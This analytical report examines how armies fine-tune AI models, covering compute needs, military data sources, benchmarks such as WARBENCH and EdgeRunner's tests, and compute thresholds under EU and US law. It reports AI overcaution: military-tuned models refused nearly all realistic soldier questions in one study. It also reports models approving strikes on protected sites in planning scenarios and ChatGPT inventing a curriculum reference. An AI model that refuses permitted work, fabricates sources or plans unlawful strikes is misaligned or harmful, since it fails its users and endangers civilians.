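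Reinforcement learning can take much more computing than ordinary fine-tuning because the model has to attempt each problem many times. Generating these attempts, which may run to thousands of tokens each, usually takes most of the computing. The amount of text an army has limits how much computing ordinary fine-tuning can use, but reinforcement learning can continue on the same problems for as long as the model improves.

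DeepSeek reported in September 2025 that turning its V3 base model into R1, mostly through reinforcement learning, took about 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips and cost $294,000. The chip time was nearly 900 times SALUTE's but only about 5% of what DeepSeek had used to train V3. At peak speed, the chips would have performed about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, but the true figure is probably much lower because chips run inefficiently when a model is generating text.

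None of the military projects described here used reinforcement learning at that scale, though FitzGerald and colleagues say they are investigating it. An army would also need problems that software can score reliably, such as attacks on a practice network or moves in a simulation. With them, it could use as much computing power as DeepSeek did and still reach only about one-twentieth of the EU threshold.

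## Is military data scarcer than computing power?

Even if a few chips can adapt a model in a day or two, an army might still lack good data to train it on. In *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that the United States has too little high-quality military data. They write that the largest language models learned mostly from the open internet rather than from combat data, and that synthetic data cannot yet reliably fill the gap.

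They are probably right about targeting, but for questions about doctrine, the US Army found enough text on a public website. Intelligence agencies hold enormous archives, but a model trained on all of them could reveal secrets to users who are not cleared to know them.

### What the Army got from public documents

Ruiz and Sell built all three versions of TRACLM from unclassified documents on the Army's publications website. In March 2023 and April 2024, simple scripts downloaded over 4,300 of them, or about 82 million tokens. Two-thirds of the documents were general orders, but these supplied a tenth of the text. Regulations supplied the most text, at 20%.

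For the first version, Ruiz and Sell assumed that the text needed almost no cleaning. They converted it to lower case, removed extra spaces and trained a small model called RedPajama on it. The model's prediction errors stopped falling within the first quarter of the 18-hour run. Without instruction tuning, the finished model could not reliably follow instructions. Converting the text to lower case may also have hurt the model's performance, because it hides the difference between an acronym such as FIST (a fire support team) and an ordinary word.

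The second version started from Llama 2 7B. Ruiz and Sell removed tables of contents, references and acknowledgments, which contain few facts. The two stages of training took eight hours on eight A40 chips. But this was the version that answered follow-up questions poorly.

The third version was Mistral 7B trained for 26 hours on 500,000 Army question-and-answer pairs written by Mixtral, mixed with 300,000 general ones. Mixtral wrote several kinds of question about each passage, and the software dropped passages that never produced a good pair.

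To compare the versions, they built MilBench, a set of multiple-choice tests. It includes 577 exam questions from the US Military Academy and the Army's staff college, and four language tests of 10,000 items each on military text. The table also shows Mistral AI's own chat version of Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, neither of which had Army training.

| Test | TRACLM 1 | TRACLM 2 | TRACLM 3 | Mistral 7B chat | Llama 3 8B |
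|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army exam questions | 31.5% | 57.7% | 69.9% | 60.8% | 72.9% |
| Fill in a missing word | 50.5% | 51.2% | 78.2% | 66.2% | 75.1% |
| Does this sentence come next? | 36.3% | 65.3% | 85.6% | 75.1% | 59.5% |
| Is this a correct paraphrase? | 67.1% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 62.4% | 67.5% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 23.2% | 73.6% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 63.4% |
| General knowledge | 24.2% | 44.6% | 61.3% | 52.0% | 66.6% |
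| Truthfulness | 20.0% | 33.0% | 50.3% | 48.5% | 36.4% |

The base model changed with each version, so the improvement is not all due to better Army data. MilBench also counts an answer only if a valid choice is among the model's five most probable next tokens. The first version scored 23% on a two-choice test, where guessing would score about 50%, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer.

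Mistral AI's chat model is a fairer comparison for the third version of TRACLM because both started from the same weights. TRACLM beat it on four of the five Army tests, including by nine points on the exam questions. But TRACLM also led by nine points on general knowledge, which training on Army manuals can hardly explain, so some of its advantage probably came from the 300,000 general pairs.

Llama 3 8B did slightly better than TRACLM on the exam, by 17 questions. That difference could be chance, but training on half a million Army pairs gave TRACLM no advantage there over a newer general model. An army that is short of data can therefore make up for some of the shortage by waiting for a company to spend more on pretraining.

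Army data seems to help most with jargon. Ruiz and Sell asked TRACLM and Zephyr, another chatbot built on Mistral 7B, how to keep an advancing brigade supplied with "Class III" and "Class V". TRACLM correctly interpreted these as fuel and ammunition, while Zephyr took them for consumables and repair parts. TRACLM also listed seven of the Army's eight principles of sustainment correctly, but gave "awareness" where the Army's manual has "integration". Ruiz and Sell nevertheless describe this as perfect recall. An army that needs exact wording should let the model look up the manual.

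### Can other models write the missing data?

Mixtral's questions and answers got much more use out of a small collection of text, but they added no facts. Ruiz and Sell told the model to use only what was in each passage. The method suits doctrine, which is already written down, but it cannot supply information that no document records, such as how an enemy changed its jamming last week.

Synthetic text can also carry mistakes from one model to the next. Certain prompts lead TRACLM to output the claim that OpenAI created it, because the general-purpose pairs included that claim and nobody removed it. This error is harmless and easy to notice, but a wrong missile range repeated in hundreds of generated answers would be harmful and hard to notice.

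Secrecy makes the method harder to use but does not rule it out. An army could run an open-weight model such as Mixtral on a classified network and have it write examples without sending anything to an outside company. The army would still need people with the right clearance to check a sample of the examples.

### Training on secrets

Much of what an intelligence analyst needs to know is classified. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The models might learn from surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, for example, according to the excerpt in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*.

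According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the companies would train the models in accredited data centres, and the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. Company staff would see the data only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon planned to try the method first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. Its earlier contracts had covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data.

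It is unclear whether any of this training has begun. Vincent's account of briefings in September covers the move away from Claude on classified networks and the speed of its replacements, but not training on secret data. That omission is weak evidence of a delay, since the Pentagon would have little reason to announce such training.

The main danger is that the model could reveal secrets to people inside the Pentagon. If the whole department shared one model, staff could learn things above their clearance. A server can limit who opens a file, but a model's weights have no access list for each fact, so any user might draw one out with the right question. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at OpenAI and Google, raised this problem in Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military*.

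Intelligence agencies divide secrets more finely than that. *These startups are racing to make AI safe for the Pentagon’s most* (German, 2026) gives the example of an Iraq analyst who should not see reports from secret agents in China. A model trained on both sets of reports might give that analyst the agents' names.

Retrieval avoids much of this risk. The system can search only documents that the analyst is allowed to read, then erase the session, so the model retains no secrets that could leak to the next user. Withdrawing a document is also much easier than removing a fact from a model's weights.

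The agency could instead train a separate low-rank adapter for each group of readers and load only the one that matches the user's clearance. This is practical because the adapters are small. But each would learn from less data, and none could learn connections between different groups' reports, which is a large part of the reason for training on secrets.

Both methods depend on correct labels, and the Pentagon is unhappy with its own. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that an October 2026 Pentagon memo blamed outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction". The Pentagon is testing AI to manage classification. Even with correct labels, facts that are harmless separately can become secret when combined. Ruiz and Sell mention this risk for TRACLM, although all its documents were public.

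### Israel's archive of intercepted conversations

The Israeli military has gone further than the Pentagon's plan. Unit 8200, its signals intelligence unit, trained a language model on Arabic conversations it had obtained partly through surveillance of Palestinians. An investigation by the Guardian and two Israeli-Palestinian outlets revealed the project in March 2025.

According to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, existing models could handle the formal Arabic of news and literature but not the spoken dialects. Transcripts of everyday calls and messages hardly exist online, so the unit used its own material. One source put the total at about 100 billion words, roughly 1,600 times as many as in TRACLM's documents. Even calls with no intelligence value were useful as examples of how people speak.

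But data alone did not get the project working. The army set up a team soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI refused to let the unit install its model on an internal network. The team made little progress until specialists from technology companies joined the unit as reservists after the Gaza war began in October 2023. According to one security source, they brought knowledge that few companies in the world had. The unit had been intercepting calls for years, so a shortage of experts seems to have held it back more than a shortage of recordings.

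Training on this archive would take far more computing than TRACLM did. Suppose the text averages two tokens per word and the model has 70 billion parameters. One pass would take

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (200 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^22 FLOP.

Both assumptions could be far from the true values, and it is unclear whether the unit started from an existing model. Still, the estimate is about as much computing power as Meta used to pretrain LLaMA-13B, and less than 1% of the EU threshold. That amount is within the budget of a national intelligence agency, though not of most university departments.

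There is no public evidence of how well the model works. The Jerusalem Post noted that it was still in training in late 2024 and that the investigation did not establish whether the army had deployed it. Training on a huge archive of conversations can teach a model a dialect without making its claims about individuals accurate. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, relay experts' warnings that such systems make mistakes and can worsen biases. Those mistakes could lead to arrests, since officers want to ask the model about individuals. The Israeli military did not answer specific questions but said that professionals use its tools in a rigorous process.

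Few other armies could collect data like this, and there are good reasons they shouldn't. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the unit took highly personal information from people it did not suspect of any crime to train a tool that might later cast suspicion on them.

### Ukraine's battlefield footage

Targeting requires a different kind of data. Drone makers want software that can keep following a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The software has to recognise a tank in smoke, under trees or through an infrared camera, which it can't learn from manuals.

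Ukraine has an unusually large collection of suitable footage. DW puts it at more than two million hours of drone video, with over five terabytes added every day. Ukraine opened its data to developers in stages:

- In January 2026 it launched the Dataroom, a secure platform where Ukrainian defence companies can train and test their software, as Gosselin-Malo (2026), in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*, reported. By June more than 100 companies had access, according to UNN's *Понад 100 українських компаній отримали доступ до бойових даних для навчання ШІ* (2026).
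- In March it offered allies the chance to train models on its data. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said the platform would not give away sensitive information, according to The Star's *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026).
- In August it agreed to make Britain the first foreign partner with access to Avengers AI Labs, a platform for training models to recognise objects on the battlefield, as Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, reported.

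British companies can train models on the Avengers data but cannot download it (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). Ukraine also anonymises the data and delays its release to protect its soldiers. Steckler and Winter-Levy think the download ban gives Ukraine bargaining power, because a partner that leaves loses access to new footage. A defence source confirmed that Britain is considering using the data for target identification and decision support (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

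Labelled video is scarcer than raw video. The Avengers collection holds more than 5 million annotated frames, which are still images with the objects in them marked and named. At 30 frames per second, 5 million frames would make up only about 46 hours of video, a tiny fraction of two million hours. The frames presumably come from thousands of recordings, so they are more varied than 46 hours of continuous video would be. Labelling them well takes people who can tell one vehicle from another in a blurred picture, and Ukraine uses operators with combat experience.

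The United States also throws away usable data. Its warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, and a Navy technology chief quoted by Steckler and Winter-Levy said the Navy captures only "minuscule percentages" of it. Better storage would help, but recordings from peacetime patrols would still show few of the targets and tricks that matter in war. American combat footage comes largely from overhead surveillance and from operations against weaker opponents.

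Ukraine's defence ministry says that systems trained on its data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. That would be a substantial benefit, but the 70% figure does not show how often the systems mistake a civilian vehicle for a target. The data loses value as both armies change their equipment and tactics, so models need regular retraining on new footage.

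The retraining itself is cheap. A medium-sized model for detecting objects needs very roughly 10^11 operations to examine an image and three times as many to learn from it. A hundred passes through 5 million images would take

(3 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^6) × 100 = 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP,

about as much as the South Korean project SALUTE probably used. The small chip on a drone is a tighter constraint, because it limits the size of the model that the drone can carry.

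### People, approval and tests

By 2024 the Army had public manuals, a free base model and a working way to adapt it with four chips in about three days. A year later, CamoGPT, an Army chatbot with 75,000 users, still ran on ordinary open-weight models. Aidan Doyle, a data engineer who works on it, told Comanse (2025), in *Army Intelligence*, "Our team does not train LLMs", but said a model made for the Army would be much better with acronyms and would base its recommendations on doctrine.

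The CamoGPT team had about eight people, five of them contractors. Perhaps they thought keeping the service running was more important, or expected the next general model to be good enough. Either way, a shortage of data or chips does not explain why CamoGPT had no Army training.

Approval can take much longer than training. In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). A model that an army has trained itself would presumably also need approval before wide use, and perhaps again after each major update.

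Connecting a model to other software also takes time. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another is simple, but the magazine found that the hardest part is rebuilding everything around the model. The Pentagon's move away from Claude fits this account, as it was still unfinished in September, more than six months after the order to stop using Anthropic's products.

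Good tests are scarce as well. An Army exam has an answer key, but some of MilBench's questions refer to material missing from the test. Ruiz and Sell also have to keep the questions private, because a model trained on them would get a meaningless score. Intelligence work is much harder to test, since the right answer may stay unknown for years. Experienced analysts would have to write and grade the questions, and agencies already need those analysts for their ordinary work.

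Chips on classified networks could also be scarce, although there is little public evidence either way. Ruiz and Sell were able to train TRACLM on the Naval Postgraduate School's machines because the documents were public, but secret text has to stay on accredited machines. An accredited machine with four chips would be enough for a model of TRACLM's size. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters would need many more chips, and training it might use chips that analysts need for running models.

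### Which shortage matters most for each task

An army that wants a model to answer questions about doctrine is unlikely to run short of either data or computing power. It can download its manuals, train a small model in days and add a retrieval system to supply the exact wording. It is more likely to lack a team to build and maintain the system, or to spend months waiting for approval.

Intelligence agencies usually have plenty of text, but they cannot safely combine it in one model. Rules about who may know what are therefore the main limit on training, and retrieval is the better choice for most of their work. Data can still be the main shortage when a model has to learn a language or dialect that people rarely write online. Unit 8200 had such data but lacked experts.

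Steckler and Winter-Levy's argument is strongest for targeting. An army with thousands of idle chips but no recent, labelled footage would train a poor target-recognition model. Synthetic images may eventually change this, but the army would still need real footage to check whether the model works.

Computing power could be the main limit on tasks that a model can practise by itself through reinforcement learning, such as attacking a simulated network, because such tasks need much less outside data.

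All of these judgements assume that someone else has pretrained a good base model. An army that had to pretrain its own would need trillions of tokens of general text and far more computing power than any project described here used.

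## How well do small military models perform against the best general ones?

A small model trained on military material can come close to a leading general model on questions about doctrine while running on a laptop. There is no good evidence that it comes as close on planning or judgement. The US Army has tried both kinds of model. It now offers its staff a choice of commercial models, but in 2026 it also helped a company tune a model on Army data.

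### EdgeRunner 20B against GPT-5

The boldest claim about a small military model is that EdgeRunner 20B matched GPT-5 on four military test sets while running on a device with no outside connection. EdgeRunner AI, which made the model in 2025 by tuning OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for military laptops, made the claim in a press release, *EdgeRunner Achieves GPT-5 Level Performance For Key Military Tasks*.

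The four test sets cover combat arms (180 questions, mainly on infantry), combat medicine (446), cyber operations (142) and general military knowledge (5,000). A former Army cyber specialist wrote the cyber questions without AI. The company used AI to help produce the other three sets, and three Army officers checked them. The models wrote free-form answers, and a third AI model compared each one with a reference answer and marked it correct, partly correct or incorrect.

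Both models can reason for a shorter or longer time before answering, so FitzGerald and colleagues tested them at low, medium and high effort. They published only errors relative to GPT-5's at medium effort. The table converts their figures to compare EdgeRunner 20B's errors with GPT-5's at the same effort.

| Test set | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms | 5% fewer (tie) | 27% fewer (tie) | 35% fewer (win) |
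| Combat medic | 8% fewer (tie) | 32% more (tie) | 69% more (loss) |
| Cyber | 24% more (tie) | 39% more (tie) | 9% fewer (tie) |
| General military knowledge | 5% more (loss) | 5% fewer (win) | 5% fewer (win) |

EdgeRunner 20B's three wins, seven ties and two losses are a good record for a model that fits on a laptop, but a tie means only that the test did not detect a difference. For example, at medium effort on the medic questions, it made 32% more errors. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 8% of the time. FitzGerald and colleagues named a winner only when that probability was below 5%, so they counted the result as a tie.

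The paper's abstract goes further, claiming that the model matches or exceeds GPT-5 "with 95%+ statistical significance" in ten of the twelve comparisons. This claim is wrong for the seven ties. To show that two models are equally good, researchers have to decide how large a difference would matter and then show that the real difference is smaller. The cyber test is much too small for this. Its medium-effort result is compatible with EdgeRunner 20B making twice as many errors as GPT-5.

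The medic results are the most worrying. As effort rose from low to high, GPT-5's errors fell by about a third while EdgeRunner 20B's rose by about a quarter. The model's size may not be the cause, because a model from another of the company's training runs did about as well as GPT-5 on these questions at medium effort. Readers also can't tell how serious the gap is without the absolute scores. A 32% increase could take the error rate from 5% to 6.6%, or from 30% to nearly 40%.

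There are other reasons to doubt the claim of parity:

- EdgeRunner AI ran the tests itself and keeps the questions private, citing national security. Members of the US military and civil servants can ask to audit them, but other researchers cannot repeat the comparison.
- Three of the test sets came from the same process that produced the training data. The company used different prompts and removed near-duplicates, but the model had still practised on similar questions. It won no comparison on the cyber questions, which a person wrote.
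- The company reports scores on these same test sets for several of its more than 40 training runs. If it used those scores to choose the final settings, they probably flatter the final model.

FitzGerald and colleagues also don't report how gpt-oss-20b scored on the military tests before tuning, so the effect of the military training is unknown. On six general tests, the tuned model was significantly worse than the original in only one of 18 comparisons, which suggests that the tuning did little harm to its general abilities.

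The South Korean project SALUTE's tuned model did less well, trailing GPT-5 by about six points on multiple-choice questions. That test may favour GPT-5 a little, because Park and colleagues used GPT-5 to decide which questions to keep. Across both projects, small tuned models seem to be near GPT-5 on doctrine, sometimes ahead and sometimes behind.

### What a doctrine test measures

One sample question from the medic set is about the steps a medic should take to prevent disease under the Army's field sanitation manual. The reference answer is to assess the environment, apply the sanitation measures, coordinate with the sanitation team and advise the unit. A model that has learned the manual's vocabulary can answer this correctly and still be no use in an actual outbreak.

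Neither model could look anything up during the tests. That put GPT-5 at a disadvantage, because it had to recall manuals that EdgeRunner 20B had probably been trained on. In practice, an army would connect either model to its documents, and EdgeRunner AI's product includes document retrieval.

Knowledge tests can also make small and large models look more alike than they are. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 20 general models on military rules, such as when troops may open fire and how they must treat detainees. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o scored highest, at 95.4%, but a Qwen model with only 7 billion parameters reached 90.9%. Mistral 7B scored lowest, at 81.1%.

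### Planning and conflicting reports

The gap is far larger when a model has to apply such rules. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised. The model acts as a commander and drafts a plan. Graders score the plan on choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of the commander's own troops, and convert the total to a scale from 0 to 1. They also check how often the plans respect the laws of war where a legal limit applies.

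| Model | Type | Decision quality | Legal compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0.84 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Closed | 0.79 | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 0.77 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Large open-weight | 0.71 | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Large open-weight | 0.69 | 79.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Large open-weight | 0.65 | 75.6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | Small open-weight | 0.22 | 35.0% |
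| Qwen3.5-4B | Small open-weight | 0.19 | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Small open-weight | 0.17 | 31.0% |

The small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them. Across all nine models, most violations seemed to occur because the model did not identify that a rule applied. A model could therefore do well on a test of legal knowledge and still produce a plan that breaks the law. Asking the five models that have a reasoning mode to reason first raised their compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

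Storing a model's weights at lower precision lets it fit on a smaller machine, but this compression made the small models worse. At 4 bits per weight, Llama-3.2-3B's legal compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. Even when compressed, the three models usually took longer on a gaming laptop than the five seconds Li and colleagues allowed for an urgent decision.

These results don't show how EdgeRunner 20B would perform, because the small models in WARBENCH have only 3 to 4 billion parameters and no military training. EdgeRunner 20B is several times larger. It also stores many of its weights at 4 bits, but OpenAI released the base model in that form. It would probably do better than the three small models, but a high score on doctrine is not evidence that it would perform nearly as well as the large ones.

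Three of the tested models, Claude, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek, also did the grading. In a trial on 27 scenarios, each agreed with human experts on the legality of 23 to 25 plans when it used a checklist written by military lawyers. Bias could have affected the order of the top few models, but it could hardly explain the gap between 0.84 and 0.17.

Even the best model, Claude, did much worse when its information was incomplete or contradictory. Its score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when Li and colleagues removed 40% of the scenario, and to 0.52 when they removed 60%. False reports lowered it further, to 0.48 when 40% of the facts conflicted with other reports. The models tended to pick one version and ignore the contradiction rather than weigh the sources or act cautiously. People also plan badly with false information, so without scores from human officers it is hard to say how much of the drop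 is a weakness of AI. But an enemy will try to deceive, and doctrine tests don't measure how models handle deception.

Staff officers also have to find information scattered across maps, orders and spreadsheets. *Mil-SCORE* (Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on this task with over 100 expert-written questions about a single training scenario. On a sample of 60 questions, GPT-4o answered 58.3% correctly, Gemini 2.5 Flash 51.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 26.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 21.7%.

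That ranking is weak evidence of military skill. The models had to open the files themselves and finish within ten steps, a limit that Palnitkar and colleagues set to control costs. GPT-4o went straight to the files, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 often used up its steps describing what it planned to do. Claude answered none of the 20 hardest questions correctly. GPT-4o did better on those than on the easy ones, which it sometimes tried to answer without looking anything up. The test shows that using tools efficiently is a separate skill from knowing doctrine. Because the results include no model tuned for military use, they can't show whether such tuning helps.

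### Using the strongest general model instead

An army can use the best general model available without tuning it, and give it military documents to search. The army can then switch to each new model without retraining anything. A tuned model stays tied to its base model, which newer models soon surpass. The US Army's TRACLM lost its advantage on exam questions to Llama 3 8B, a newer general model of similar size.

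Something similar happened in medicine. In 2023, Microsoft researchers got GPT-4 to answer about 90% of a set of US medical licensing questions correctly, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, a Google model tuned for medicine. They added similar solved questions to each prompt and combined several attempts, without retraining GPT-4. This is also a test of exam knowledge, but it shows how quickly a general model can overtake a specialised one.

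The best military evidence for this strategy comes from the US Army War College, which trains senior officers. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes how faculty panels gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the college's oral exam in early 2026. The models received no course materials, and examiners pressed them with unscripted follow-up questions. All four passed, with Claude averaging 3.98, ChatGPT and Grok 3.38 each, and Gemini 3.28 on a scale where 4.33 is an A+.

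Only eight examiners took part, and all knew they were examining AI. Some sessions lasted about 15 minutes, much shorter than a student's exam. The examiners' comments ranged from "barely passing" to "among the best students I've seen in five years". Boyce and colleagues caution that passing does not show that an AI has the judgement an officer needs.

Access to current documents might have prevented some of the models' mistakes. ChatGPT described an outdated procurement process as current, and Gemini gave the wrong name for the concept that guides how the US armed services fight together. But ChatGPT also invented a reference to the college's curriculum, a kind of error that retrieval reduces but doesn't eliminate.

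### How the Army moved from CamoGPT to commercial models

CamoGPT, the Army's own chatbot, started as a prototype running open-weight models. Its listing on Tradewind AI, a Pentagon marketplace for AI products, shows that users could upload documents for it to search. Thousands of people were using it every day by January 2026.

The U.S. Army had launched a commercial alternative in May 2025. Its announcement, *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025), describes a platform from the company Ask Sage that offers models from OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and others, under a contract worth up to $49 million. The Army said the workspace had updated 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week, which would have taken people 50,000 hours. The Army used the workspace to write the announcement, which gives no error rate for those descriptions.

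A month later the Pentagon paid another $10 million to open the workspace to its combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the defence secretary's office (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion* (2025)). By January 2026 the workspace offered more than 23 models, and the Army had returned CamoGPT to research, mainly to test AI agents (DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* (2026)). The Air Force planned to retire its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, after the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, while the Coast Guard kept developing one called Ask Hamilton.

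CDAO (2026) also announced that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's shared platform, would take over GAMECHANGER, a search tool for defence policy, that June. The Army's experimental planning software, COA-GPT, lets developers replace one component without rebuilding the rest, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). That makes it easier to adopt a better model when one appears.

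The Army has not published a comparison, so none of this proves that commercial models did better on Army work. Convenience probably mattered as much as quality. CamoGPT's small team could not maintain a service for the whole Army and also keep up with every new model.

The Army is still tuning models. In August 2026 EdgeRunner AI and the Army centre behind CamoGPT announced EdgeRunner-Camo, an open-weight model tuned partly on data from CamoGPT. The company claims in Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate* that the model reduced errors by up to 37% on six new Army tests. The announcement does not name the comparison model, and "up to" means that 37% was the best of the six results.

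### When a small tuned model is the better choice

A small model is most useful to a unit without a reliable network. If an enemy jams the connection or destroys the data centre, the unit can't use even the best cloud model. Colonel Chris Anderson, who manages data and AI projects for the Army, said that computing is almost unlimited at the strategic level, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story" (Heininger (2025), in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*). Another official said the Army wants soldiers to be able to fine-tune models in the field.

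Ordinary laptops can run small models fast enough for short answers. FitzGerald and colleagues measured gpt-oss-20b at 23 tokens a second on a MacBook Air and 95 on a more powerful MacBook Pro, compared with 155 for GPT-5 through its API. A 300-word answer would take about 17 seconds on the Air, plus any time spent reasoning. Running a model locally also avoids per-use charges. FitzGerald and colleagues estimated that, at 25 requests each working day, GPT-5 would cost about $250 per user per year for questions and nearly $6,300 for agent tasks. The comparison excludes the price of the laptops.

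A unit that can only run a small model must choose between a tuned model and an untuned one of the same size, so GPT-5 is not the relevant comparison. SALUTE's results suggest that tuning is then worth its modest cost. That applies mainly to answering questions, and a model's recall of doctrine does not show that it will act sensibly as an agent carrying out tasks. According to Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026), EdgeRunner AI released such an agent in April 2026, called WarClaw, which former military operators trained.

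Secrecy is a weaker reason to choose a small model. Secret data must be processed on hardware that the armed forces control or trust, but a headquarters with a classified server can run a large open-weight model or a government edition. A small model makes sense when no such server is available.

Military tuning does not necessarily reduce refusals either. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) had US Army veterans write 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that the veterans thought a model might refuse. EdgeRunner 20B, which EdgeRunner AI had advertised as equal to GPT-5 on key military tasks, refused 96.7% of them. The untuned gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0%.

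The choice of base model seems to matter more. EdgeRunner Medium, which the company tuned from a Mistral model, refused 33.8% of requests, while DeepSeek's R1 refused 25.8% with no military training. When the company tried to remove refusals from EdgeRunner 20B, its refusal rate fell to 29.0%, and its scores on other military tasks dropped by an average of 2%.

These rates come from questions chosen to provoke refusals, so they don't show how often a model refuses ordinary work. The highest refusal rates in *ARMOR 2025* were under 2%. The veterans' test also counts answers without checking whether they are right. Its closed models were the public versions, so an army that can get a government edition with fewer refusals has less reason to accept a weaker model.

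## How do compute thresholds count a model that someone else fine-tunes?

A civilian company that adapted a model exactly as the South Korean project SALUTE did would have no obligations under the compute thresholds of the European Union, California or New York. SALUTE's training used at most 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP. The lowest of these thresholds is about 77 times higher, and the highest about 77,000 times. Pretraining the base model took over a thousand times as much compute as SALUTE's training, but the laws generally hold the company that pretrained the model responsible for that compute.

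### The EU's two thresholds and its one-third rule

The AI Act's rules on models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). They place some duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, and heavier ones on providers whose models may pose a "systemic risk". A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that keeping a model in-house does not always avoid these duties.

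The Act describes a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission added that it normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The threshold is only indicative, so a model that only transcribes speech would not qualify even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model could qualify with less than 10^23. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm summary, still gave 10^23 as the current figure in July 2026, after lawmakers had amended other parts of the Act.

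Meta's original LLaMA-13B took about 8 × 10^22 FLOP to pretrain, just under the EU's lowest threshold. ChatBIT, the Chinese military model built on it, would therefore fall below that threshold even if a regulator counted all of Meta's pretraining compute.

The threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a model above it is as capable as the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than presumed, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

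The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. Under the guidelines, this normally happens only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The Commission chose a ratio because training on the same data takes more computing when the model is larger, so a fixed number would have been stricter on people who modify large models.

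SALUTE's base model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, took roughly 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train if Alibaba used all 36 trillion tokens reported for the Qwen3 family. It probably did, since the guidelines include calculations for two unnamed models trained on 36 trillion tokens each, and their sizes, 600 million and 1.7 billion parameters, match the two smallest Qwen3 models. The threshold for SALUTE's developers to become the provider is a third of the base model's compute, which is about 440 times the upper bound for SALUTE's fine-tuning. Even if Alibaba had used only a tenth as many tokens, the threshold would still be about 44 times that upper bound.

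No army is likely to reach a third of the original training compute by training on its own documents. If the model stays the same size, a third of the compute means a third of the tokens, which is 12 trillion for this Qwen model. The US Army's public documents contain about 82 million tokens, so the Army would have to train on them almost 150,000 times. Even with the Israeli archive of intercepted conversations, which has roughly 200 billion tokens, an army would have to train on it 60 times.

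Reinforcement learning could get closer, but even DeepSeek used only about 5% as much chip time to turn V3 into R1 as it had used to train V3. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its criterion and describes it as "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* presents this as a benefit because most developers can build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties.

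### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers "frontier models", meaning foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

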